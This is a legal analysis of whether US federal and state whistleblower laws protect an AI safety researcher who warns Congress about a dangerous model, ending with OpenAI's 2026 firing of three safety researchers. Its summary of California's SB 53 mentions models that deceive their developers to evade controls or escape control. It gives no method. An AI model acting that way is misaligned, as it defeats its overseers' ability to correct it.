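An employee whose employer retaliates against her has three years to complain to the inspector general, the internal watchdog of the agency that awarded the contract. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, the inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate and report, and the head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. The agency can order the company to reinstate her, compensate her and pay her legal costs. If the agency refuses or takes too long, she can sue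 in federal court and ask for a jury. A company generally can't defend itself by saying that a Pentagon official asked it to punish her, unless the official had the authority to order the punishment and gave the company no choice.

Employees cannot waive their rights under these laws, but they may still have to arbitrate. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held that the ban on waivers does not invalidate an arbitration agreement. The Senate passed a bill in April 2026 that would change this. The committee version of the Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025) would stop employers from using arbitration agreements to take away an employee's choice of forum. It would also keep the protection for reporting danger to public health or safety, and the danger still would not have to relate to a contract.

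The bill would also remove an exception for intelligence work. Neither law now protects a contractor's employee who discloses something about an intelligence agency's activities, or something she discovered while working for one. Several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department, so an employee on a "defence contract" may have no protection under the ordinary defence law. A separate law covers intelligence contractors, but the only legislators it lists are the intelligence committees and their members, so it would not protect a disclosure to the Judiciary Committee.

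Federal agencies also may not fund a contract with a company whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators or law enforcement officials in federal agencies. This rule would not release Dana from a promise that kept her from writing to the Senate about a danger.

### Laws that protect only government employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect Dana because she works for a private company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *whistleblowing 101* describes the Act as protecting most executive branch employees, including when they report a substantial and specific danger. A government scientist who ran the same test on the same model could therefore warn the committee with much less fear for her job.

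The Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912, which Dana could cite in her public policy defence, does not protect her job either. It refers to "employees", but it is part of the federal civil service laws, which use that word for people who work for the government. The Act is also hard for government employees to enforce. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, quoted by the Employment Law Group, a law firm, calls it a "right without a remedy" because it does not let an employee sue.

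### Colleagues who act together, and reports of discrimination

The National Labor Relations Act covers most private-sector employees, whether or not they belong to a union. It protects them when they act together to improve their pay or working conditions, and in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court accepted that such action can include appeals to legislators. The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so the head of a safety team might not be protected.

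This Act may not protect Dana, because she acted alone and her complaint was about a product. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), nursing home employees had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that the Act did not protect the call because the employees were acting for the residents and not for themselves. An employee who warns that a model endangers the public also appears to be acting for others.

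She would have a better claim if she and her colleagues had asked senators to stop AI companies from punishing employees who raise concerns, since fear of dismissal is a working condition. Even then, the Act might not protect them if they revealed confidential technical information in doing so. An employee must file a charge with the Board within six months and cannot sue the company herself under this part of the law. The Board can order the company to reinstate her with back pay.

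Lemoine might have had stronger protection under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers from punishing someone for opposing discrimination at work. Title VII does not list who may receive a complaint, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accepts that employees may reasonably complain to people outside the company. Going to a senator's office could therefore count as protected opposition, but the law would have covered only his complaint about how Google treated its workers.

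### Which AI developers these laws cover

Most of the leading American developers are now publicly traded, so Sarbanes-Oxley applies to them. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have been for years. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public on 12 June 2026, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*. Anthropic followed on 19 November. The Act would probably not have covered an Anthropic researcher who told a committee in October that the company was deceiving its investors, but it would cover one who did so in December.

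OpenAI is the main exception. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready for a listing in 2027. The confidential paperwork it filed in June does not register its shares or require it to publish regular reports. Until one of those things happens, its employees must rely on the narrow argument from *Lawson*.

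A company's US stock listing may not help its staff who work abroad. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect a man who worked for the company's subsidiaries in Argentina and Brazil. The law would probably not protect a researcher at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London either.

It is harder to say which companies count as federal contractors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft clearly do, because they have shared a large Pentagon cloud contract since 2022. So does SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Defense Department and astronauts for NASA. Meta appears to do much less federal business.

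In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "other transaction" agreements, which the department uses to buy prototypes outside the normal procurement rules. Legally, these are neither procurement contracts nor grants, and the defence whistleblower law mentions only contracts and grants. An employer could therefore argue that such an agreement does not make it a contractor. OpenAI also signed through a separate company, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the contractor laws do not mention affiliates.

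An employee could answer both arguments by finding an ordinary contract or subcontract. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have also sold their chatbots to civilian agencies. But in early 2026, after a dispute over military uses, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company went to court. The defence law defines a contractor as a person "awarded a contract with an agency", so a contract that has ended might still count, but an employee would be safer relying on one still in force.

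### How Dana would fare

The results below apply if Dana's employer fired her for sending the summary to the committee. She qualifies under the contractor laws only if the danger is substantial and specific.

| Dana's situation | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | Contractor laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developer with no federal business | No | No | No |
| Private developer with a federal contract she does not work on | No | No | Arguably yes, but a court might require a link to the contract |
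| Private developer, and she works on an ordinary defence contract | No | No | Probably yes if the danger concerns that work |
| Private developer, and she found the danger while working for an intelligence agency | No | No | No |
| Listed developer, and she reports only the danger | No | No | Depends on its federal contracts |
| Listed developer, and she also reports that it misled investors | Yes, if her belief was reasonable | Only if she had already told the SEC | Depends on its federal contracts |

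Dana can find out which of these situations is hers. Federal agencies must make sure that contractors tell their employees about these rights in writing, so she may have received a notice with her other employment papers. The government also publishes a searchable database of its contracts, excluding classified ones. She should check before she writes to the committee, because whether she has a federal claim could depend on which agency is involved.

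## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

If no federal law protects Dana's job, a state law might. Her employer, like most other leading American developers, is headquartered in California. But New York's law suits her summary much better, because it protects a worker who warns Congress about a danger even if nobody has broken a law. California's general whistleblower law requires her to suspect a violation, and its newer AI law may not cover reports to Congress.

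### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers private and public employees. An employer may not have a rule that stops an employee from giving information to "a government or law enforcement agency", a manager, or "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry" (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). The employer also may not punish her for doing so.

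The public-body provision matters most to an employee who goes to a legislature. A state legislative committee holding hearings on AI safety would clearly qualify, and a congressional committee probably would too. The section protects providing information as well as testifying, so an employee could write to such a committee without an invitation. But if the Senate committee had no inquiry under way when Dana wrote, she would have to argue that Congress is a government agency, which is doubtful.

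Dana must also have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a law or regulation, and she has no violation in mind. However, her information may disclose a violation of a recent statute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models since January 2026. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model.

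Suppose Dana's employer released the model and left her test result out of that summary, or skipped a safeguard that its own framework required. She could then report a suspected violation of state law, and SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5 for employees who do this. But, as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, she would need to have suspected the violation when she wrote to the committee, so she should compare her result with the company's published documents before sending anything.

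Section 1102.5 also does not apply to policies that keep trade secrets confidential, or to an employer's actions against employees who reveal them. Read literally, this exception would let a company dismiss someone who disclosed a trade secret while reporting a crime. The company would still have to show that the information was a trade secret, and Dana's test result may not be one. If it is, the Defend Trade Secrets Act would not protect her from being dismissed.

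### SB 53's protection for safety staff

SB 53 also contains a separate whistleblower law for AI companies. It applies to any "frontier developer", which means a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls outside a test designed to provoke this. Dana, a safety researcher, almost certainly qualifies, but a product engineer who happened to see the same result probably would not. Blake Lemoine might not have qualified either, since he was testing a chatbot for discriminatory speech.

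Contractors have no protection under this part of SB 53. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called contractors' status a central question. They thought covering contractors could make companies more accountable but would also cost more, because developers might need extra reporting channels. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill.

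A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. Either the developer has violated SB 53's safety rules, or its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

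- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

If Dana's test showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, she would have a good chance of meeting this threshold. She would not meet it if the model encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, even if it harmed thousands of them, because each case would be a separate incident. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so an employee who objects to a lawful military use of a model cannot rely on it.

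Sayidali and colleagues think a plain "substantial and specific danger" standard is better suited to risks as uncertain as those of advanced AI. They are probably right, because a researcher who has just seen an alarming result may not know how many people could be hurt. However, she needs only reasonable cause for her belief and does not have to prove that 51 people would be hurt.

SB 53 restricts secrecy more than section 1102.5 does. It forbids developers from signing or enforcing a contract that prevents a protected disclosure, and it has no exception for trade secrets. It is overridden only where it strictly conflicts with federal law or with a developer's contract with the federal government.

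A dismissed employee can sue under SB 53, using the contributing factor test, and recover her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order against the company while the case is pending. When deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order.

### The anonymous internal channel

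Developers with revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company. An employee needs only a good faith belief to use this channel, so an honest but unreasonable fear qualifies. The company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any she has accused.

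This lets Dana reach the board without going through her manager. But if only five people saw the test, the company could easily guess who reported it. The company would also know that someone was worried enough to report the result, and would suspect the same five people if a Senate committee heard about it a month later.

### Whether Congress is a "federal authority"

Outside the company, SB 53 lets employees report to the state attorney general or "a federal authority". The law doesn't define "federal authority", and no court appears to have decided whether it includes Congress.

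Dana could point out that section 1102.5 refers to a government "agency", while legislators chose a broader word for SB 53. That act requires courts to interpret it liberally. Its findings mention a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks", and a Senate committee makes policy.

Her employer could reply that another part of the act gives law enforcement and public safety agencies as examples of an "authority". The only state recipient listed is the attorney general, who also enforces the law. It would be odd for California to protect a report to the US Senate but not one to its own state senate, which isn't on the list. The employer's reading is probably a little stronger, and Dana would take a serious risk by relying on hers.

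She could safely report to the attorney general, who may pass her report to the state legislature or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain her report through a records request. From 2027 the attorney general must also send the state legislature an annual summary of employees' reports, without names. Legislators may therefore learn of her concern, but the attorney general decides how much they hear. Reporting to the attorney general would not protect her email to the Senate.

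### New York's general whistleblower law

New York's law solves both problems and applies to every industry. Labor Law section 740, published as the New York State Legislature's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, lists the US Congress, all state legislatures and all elected local bodies, along with their members and employees, as permitted recipients. Dana's email to committee staff would clearly qualify, as would testimony at a hearing like the New York City Council's in October.

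An employee may report anything her employer does that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until January 2022 the law required an actual violation, so it would not have covered Dana. It now also protects former employees and individual contractors. It applies whether or not the report falls within the employee's job duties, so a company cannot argue that a safety researcher is unprotected because reporting dangers is her job.

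Dana should word her report carefully, because the law refers to an "activity, policy or practice of the employer". A company might argue that a model's answers in a test are none of these. She could avoid that argument by describing what the company was doing about the result, such as preparing to release the model anyway.

### The duty to tell the employer first

Section 740 requires Dana to make a good faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the danger before she tells a legislature about it. She could lose her claim if she doesn't. The law does not specify how long she must wait.

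She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the practice could endanger a child. She can also skip it if she reasonably believes that telling a supervisor would lead to physical harm or to someone destroying or concealing evidence, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

Dana's manager probably knew the result, since the company ran the test. But she would also need a reason to think he would do nothing, such as an email in which he told the team to drop the subject. If she had no such reason, she should write to him, keep a copy and wait. The message would make her an obvious suspect if the committee later heard about the test, but the law would at least forbid the company from punishing her for telling him.

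The duty to notify the company applies only when an employee discloses information on her own initiative. A separate paragraph protects anyone who provides information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, and it does not require notice to the company. A New York employee therefore has one more reason to ask, before she sends anything, whether the committee has opened an inquiry.

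If her employer punishes her, she has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. She can get her job back and recover lost pay, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. But if her claim had no basis in law or fact, the judge can order her to pay the company's legal fees.

Section 740 does not mention confidentiality agreements, so a company that could not fire Dana might still sue her for breach of contract. She could argue that the lawsuit was illegal retaliation, since the law forbids employers to "penalize" an employee for a protected report. But a court might read "penalize" as covering only punishments at work.

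### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains no protection against retaliation. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, an early version would have forbidden large developers to retaliate against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

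In New York, section 740 protects AI workers along with other workers, and the RAISE Act preserves their rights under other laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes New York as lacking whistleblower provisions entirely, but this is true only of the RAISE Act.

The RAISE Act also creates new violations for employees to report. Developers must notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, for example, and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. An employee who could not show that a danger was specific enough might still reasonably believe that her employer had broken one of these rules. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the RAISE Act, but if the company fired her for reporting the violation, she could sue under section 740.

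### Illinois's Whistleblower Act

Until the end of 2024, Illinois's whistleblower law protected an employee who testified before "a legislative commission or committee" if she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* removed the reference to legislative bodies. It also extended protection to reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, and an employee now needs only a good faith belief. Illinois is therefore now an exception to the rule in most states, which protect only reports of legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only one.

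It is less clear whether an employee may still take such a report to Congress. The Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act* now protects disclosures to a "public body" that is conducting an investigation. The definition covers the state, its officers and boards, local governments, school districts, and "any institution supported in whole or in part by public funds". A committee of the Illinois legislature should qualify as part of the state. Congress is also publicly funded, but everything else on the list belongs to Illinois, so a judge might read the phrase as covering only Illinois institutions. The Act separately protects reports to a "government or law enforcement agency", but it is disputed whether Congress is an agency.

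An employee who wins can get her job back, with back pay, interest and legal costs. The court must also award her a $10,000 penalty and can award damages of up to $10,000. The state attorney general can also sue the employer, and retaliation is a misdemeanour.

### Illinois's AI law, SB 315

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of the whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of a covered employee, the catastrophic threshold and the undefined "federal authority". It adds the Illinois Emergency Management Agency to the list of recipients. SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine present both as improvements in the Illinois act.

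Illinois's copy of SB 53 is weaker in one respect because it leaves out the provisions on lawsuits, legal fees and temporary orders. The new act creates no private right of action, so an employee cannot sue under it and would have to use the Whistleblower Act instead.

SB 315 makes this easier by adding a sentence to the Whistleblower Act. From January, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing in good faith any violation of the new AI law. The sentence covers all employees, not just safety staff, and does not limit who may receive the disclosure. Read literally, it protects a report to a senator and perhaps even to a newspaper.

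This could be an Illinois employee's best argument if she goes to Congress, but she must report a violation, not just a danger. She will also have fewer violations to report in the first year because the duty to publish and follow a safety framework does not begin until 2028.

An apparent drafting mistake in the act could expose her. The act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but section 20 is the one that deals with those reports. Someone seeking her report could argue that it is not exempt, although a court would probably correct the error.

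### Remote staff

An employee who works from home in another state generally has to rely on the law of the state where she mainly works. In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), for example, the California Supreme Court applied California's law on pay statements to flight crew based in the state, although the airline had its headquarters in Chicago. By the same reasoning, a researcher who works from Denver for a San Francisco company might not be able to use California's whistleblower laws. She could argue that managers in San Francisco decided to fire her, but she might not win. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees who work remotely of their rights, but does not specify whether this includes employees outside California.

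In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), New York's highest court held that a man who worked in Atlanta could not use the state's discrimination laws, even though managers in New York had dismissed him, because he had felt the impact in Georgia. A judge might well apply the same test of where the employee felt the impact to section 740. That section allows an employee to sue in the county where her employer has its main office, but this determines which New York court hears a case and probably does not extend the law to people who work elsewhere.

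The Illinois Whistleblower Act applies to companies with at least one employee in the state. If a San Francisco developer has a single engineer working from home in Chicago, the Act covers both the company and the engineer. Having such a colleague would not help Dana, because Illinois courts presume that state laws do not govern events that happen mainly elsewhere.

### Choice-of-law clauses

Many employment contracts contain a choice-of-law clause, which names the state whose law governs the agreement. The clause can affect whether a confidentiality agreement is enforceable, but it has less effect on a retaliation claim because that claim is based on a statute rather than the contract. Courts commonly refuse to apply the chosen law if it would violate a fundamental policy of a state with a stronger interest in the dispute.

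For disputes that arise in California, section 925 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from requiring someone who mainly lives and works there to give up the protection of California law or to litigate or arbitrate in another state. The employee can cancel such a clause unless her own lawyer negotiated it. If Dana's contract named Delaware law, she could still use section 1102.5 and SB 53.

Dana probably could not use the same device to obtain New York's protection. Courts sometimes let a contract extend a state's law to parties outside the state. In *Gravquick v. Trimble* (2003), the Ninth Circuit allowed a Danish distributor to rely on a California statute because its contract chose California law and the statute had no geographical limit. But a court that treats a whistleblower law as protection for local workers may not follow *Gravquick*. Dana would be safer if she had been working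 in New York when she wrote to the committee.

### How Dana would fare in each state

The table applies if Dana lives and works in the state concerned, her employer is a frontier developer, and she reports only a danger.

| State and law | Is a danger enough? | May she tell Senate committee staff? | Is her summary protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No, she must suspect a violation | Probably, if the committee is holding an inquiry | No |
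| California, SB 53 | Yes, if it results from a catastrophic risk | Only if Congress is a "federal authority" | Uncertain |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | Yes | Yes, if she told a supervisor first or an exception applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | No protection for employees | No protection for employees | No |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | Unclear, since the Act does not name Congress | Uncertain |
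| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes, if it results from a catastrophic risk | Only if Congress is a "federal authority" | Uncertain, and she could not sue under it |

### Federal proposals to override state AI laws

Congress could preempt some of these protections by passing a federal law that displaces them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

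A more specific proposal came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office says that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would set national standards on whistleblowing and other matters, which state attorneys general could enforce. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and argued that the bill would turn the current minimum standards into a maximum.

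The draft would probably leave section 740, section 1102.5 and most of the Illinois Whistleblower Act in place, because they apply to all industries and do not regulate AI development. SB 53 and SB 315 are at much greater risk. If the draft displaced SB 53's safety duties as well as its whistleblower rules, section 1102.5 would also become less useful to AI workers. An employee could no longer report her company's breach of its own safety framework as a violation of California law, and would again have to find another law the company had broken.

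## When the employer says the reason was a breach of confidentiality

Suppose one of these laws does protect Dana, perhaps because she works in New York and warned her manager first. The company fires her anyway, and its letter says only that she sent confidential information to outsiders. She now has to prove that the firing was retaliation, but the company's stated reason looks honest because she did break her agreement.

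### What Dana has to prove

Dana must first show that the statute protects her disclosure. A judge will want to know what she sent, who received it and what she believed at the time. Her dated email to the committee proves most of this, which is one advantage it has over a phone call.

She must then show that the people who fired her knew about the disclosure. The more carefully she kept it secret, the harder this is to prove. But suspicion can be enough. In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe* (1994), a federal appeals court accepted that an employer can illegally retaliate against a worker whom it only suspects of complaining to safety inspectors. If a senator quoted Dana's test result in a letter to the company, her managers might guess that she was the source and fire her without waiting for proof.

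The company must also have done something to the employee that the law counts as punishment. Firing qualifies, and milder treatment can too. After Anthony Menendez reported the oil services company Halliburton to the SEC, Halliburton told his colleagues that he was the source, and they began to avoid him. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that exposing him was retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An AI company that shut a whistleblower out of a share sale would probably have trouble arguing that the exclusion was harmless.

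Causation is usually the hardest thing to prove. Managers rarely write down that they are firing someone for talking to Congress, so employees rely on indirect evidence, such as a firing soon after the disclosure, an explanation that keeps changing, or a colleague who broke the same rule and kept his job. Timing is weaker evidence if the trouble began before the disclosure. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that going ahead with a plan the employer was already considering is not evidence of retaliation. Google could have made that argument about Blake Lemoine.

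### The contributing factor test and the "but for" test

Suppose Dana's managers fired her both for emailing the committee and for finishing a project late. Under the contributing factor test, she needs to show only that the email played some part in their decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her for the late project alone. That is a heavier burden than the usual one in civil cases, where a party wins if its account is more likely than not.

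Under the "but for" test, Dana has to prove that she would still have her job if she had not sent the email. The email need not be the only reason she was fired, but if the late project would have been enough on its own, she loses. The Supreme Court applied this test to retaliation claims under Title VII in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). The two tests produce different results mainly when nobody can tell what would have happened without the email, in which case the company loses under the first test and the employee loses under the second.

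Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal contractor laws and California's whistleblower laws all use the contributing factor test. The contractor laws also let an employee establish causation by showing that the official who punished her knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterwards. New York's section 740 has no such rule. It gives employers a defence if they acted on other grounds, and courts have generally expected the employee to prove "but for" causation. Dana would therefore find it harder to prove why she lost her job under section 740, the state law that best fits her summary.

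The leading decision on the contributing factor test is *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research for the bank UBS on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS fired him in February 2012 and said it was cutting staff. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

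The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that his report contributed to the firing, but does not have to prove that the employer wanted to retaliate. The Court wrote that Congress had decided employers should not base such decisions on whistleblowing, "not even a little bit".

After Murray's victory, the appeals court ordered a new trial in February 2025, by two votes to one, because the judge had told the jury it was enough for his report to have "tended to affect" the decision. The majority thought the report must actually have affected the decision. Other courts have long used the looser wording, so an employee's chances may depend a little on where she sues.

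Whoever fires Dana may feel no hostility towards whistleblowers and may sincerely believe that anyone who emails internal test results to outsiders must be fired. If the law required a wish to retaliate, that sincerity could defeat her claim. Under *Murray*, she does not have to prove such a wish, though a court applying a differently worded law might disagree.

### When the disclosure is also the offence

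Most retaliation cases involve two separate events. For example, an employee reports fraud in March and misses a deadline in April, and the court has to decide which one led to his firing. In Dana's case, the same email is both the disclosure that the law protects and the breach of confidentiality that the company punished.

If the company says it fired her for sending test results to a Senate committee, it has admitted that the disclosure contributed to the firing. To win, it would have to prove that it would have fired her even without the disclosure. But without the disclosure, there would have been no breach of confidentiality to punish. On this reasoning, an employer that gives a protected disclosure as its reason should nearly always lose under the contributing factor test.

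The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the case of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal. In 2003 he told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration had cancelled marshals' missions on overnight flights despite a warning of hijackings. The agency fired him for revealing what its regulations classed as sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Court held that he kept his whistleblower protection even though he had broken an agency regulation, partly because an agency could otherwise escape the whistleblower law by writing a rule against disclosure. A company's confidentiality policy deserves even less weight than a federal regulation, although MacLean's case depended on the wording of a law that does not cover private employees.

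Dana's employer would therefore have a stronger defense if it said it fired her for something connected with the email rather than for sending it. It could cite forwarding a file to her private account, opening a folder she had no reason to open, or lying when the security team asked about the email. Courts accept that a whistleblower law does not excuse everything an employee does in order to make a report, as the cases on copied documents show. Dana copied nothing, so her employer has fewer such reasons to give. If investigators question her, she should ask for a lawyer and should not deny sending the email, because no statute would protect her from being fired for lying.

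An investigation can also uncover unrelated misconduct. In *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016), a track foreman reported an injury, and the railway's investigation found that he had taken some of its used wooden ties. It fired him for theft. A jury found for him under a railway safety law that uses the contributing factor test, but the appeals court reversed, reasoning that the injury report was not the reason for the firing just because it had started the investigation. An AI company could similarly search a researcher's accounts after a leak to Congress and fire her for something else it found there. She could still argue that the company would not have looked so closely at another employee.

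If the company discovers a breach only after firing her, she can still win, but she will recover less. Christine McKennon, a secretary at the Nashville Banner newspaper, copied confidential financial records before the paper dismissed her. She sued, alleging that it had fired her because of her age, and the paper learned about the copies when its lawyers questioned her under oath. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court let her claim continue because the paper could not have fired her for something it did not know about. But the Court held that someone in her position should not normally get her job back, and that her back pay should generally stop on the day the employer found out.

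### How often employees win, and how long it takes

The best-known figures are old and discouraging. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found that 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, a Labor Department investigation, and 6.5% won on appeal to the department's judges. He blamed officials and judges for reading the Act narrowly. Many employees therefore lost over whether the Act covered them or their reports, before causation became an issue. Dana would face much the same arguments about coverage.

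A researcher's chances today may be somewhat better. Congress has since widened the Act, and the Supreme Court has decided *Lawson* and *Murray* for employees. Win rates also leave out settlements, and a company that expects to lose has good reason to settle. But nobody can calculate a success rate for AI workers who go to Congress, because courts have heard almost no such cases.

A claim usually takes years. The Labor Department is supposed to investigate a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within 60 days, but its inspector general reported in 2020 that whistleblower investigations took an average of 279 days to close. A hearing and appeals can follow. UBS fired Murray 13 years before the appeals court ordered his second trial, and MacLean waited almost nine years after his dismissal for the Supreme Court to rule. Cases that reach the Supreme Court are unusually slow, but Charles Matthew Erhart needed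 about seven years to get a verdict in San Diego. Dana would have to live without her salary and unvested shares for at least part of that time, and by the end the model she warned about would probably have been replaced several times.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang show that outsiders may learn little about an alleged breach of confidentiality. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

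Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, traces the dispute to a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The model's design was said to improve its performance but make its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a leak and looked for the source. That month its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside safety researcher. It fired them on 1 October.

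OpenAI has described the offence only in general terms. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the firings with METR or the break-in. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which might or might not be the same as its model designs.

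The three researchers answered in a four-page letter on 8 October, denying that they had leaked concerns about Astra to The Information, which ran the September article, or committed any misconduct in their dealings with METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by supporters of AI whistleblowers, quotes their claim that they had never dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Wang said she had opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni, who had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning understandable, said he was told that he had lost OpenAI's trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

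These accounts can be partly reconciled. OpenAI may have had a different complaint about each researcher, and all of the complaints may have involved sensitive information. But if Korbak and Balesni are right about what they heard, managers privately objected to their contacts with safety organisations, while the company publicly denied that the firings were related to safety concerns. A lawyer for the researchers would emphasise that difference. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators can still break the rules by sharing information he isn't allowed to share.

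The disappearing messages prove little either way. They could have hidden a leak, but many people use them to keep ordinary conversations private, and neither side can now produce them. Greenblatt also had some connection to OpenAI. He had been at Redwood Research, and Nolan reports that OpenAI admitted Redwood and METR for six days after the break-in. That would not have entitled OpenAI's employees to discuss model designs with him on Signal, but a jury might wonder how clear the rule was.

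Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask employees for personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text messages. But it makes an exception for messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A suspected leak would probably qualify, so Dana's employer could ask to see what she had written to a Senate aide. She could refuse to unlock her phone, but the company might fire her for refusing.

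### The letter from twenty House Democrats

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin reports that their letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. The representatives asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to continue its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

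Some of the questions would matter in a lawsuit. For example, if other employees had shared similar material with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would struggle to prove that it would have fired the three researchers anyway. The researchers could demand that information through the court, while twenty members of the minority party can only ask for it.

OpenAI is not known to have answered. It did reply to an earlier letter from Rep. Greg Casar, but he called that response insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

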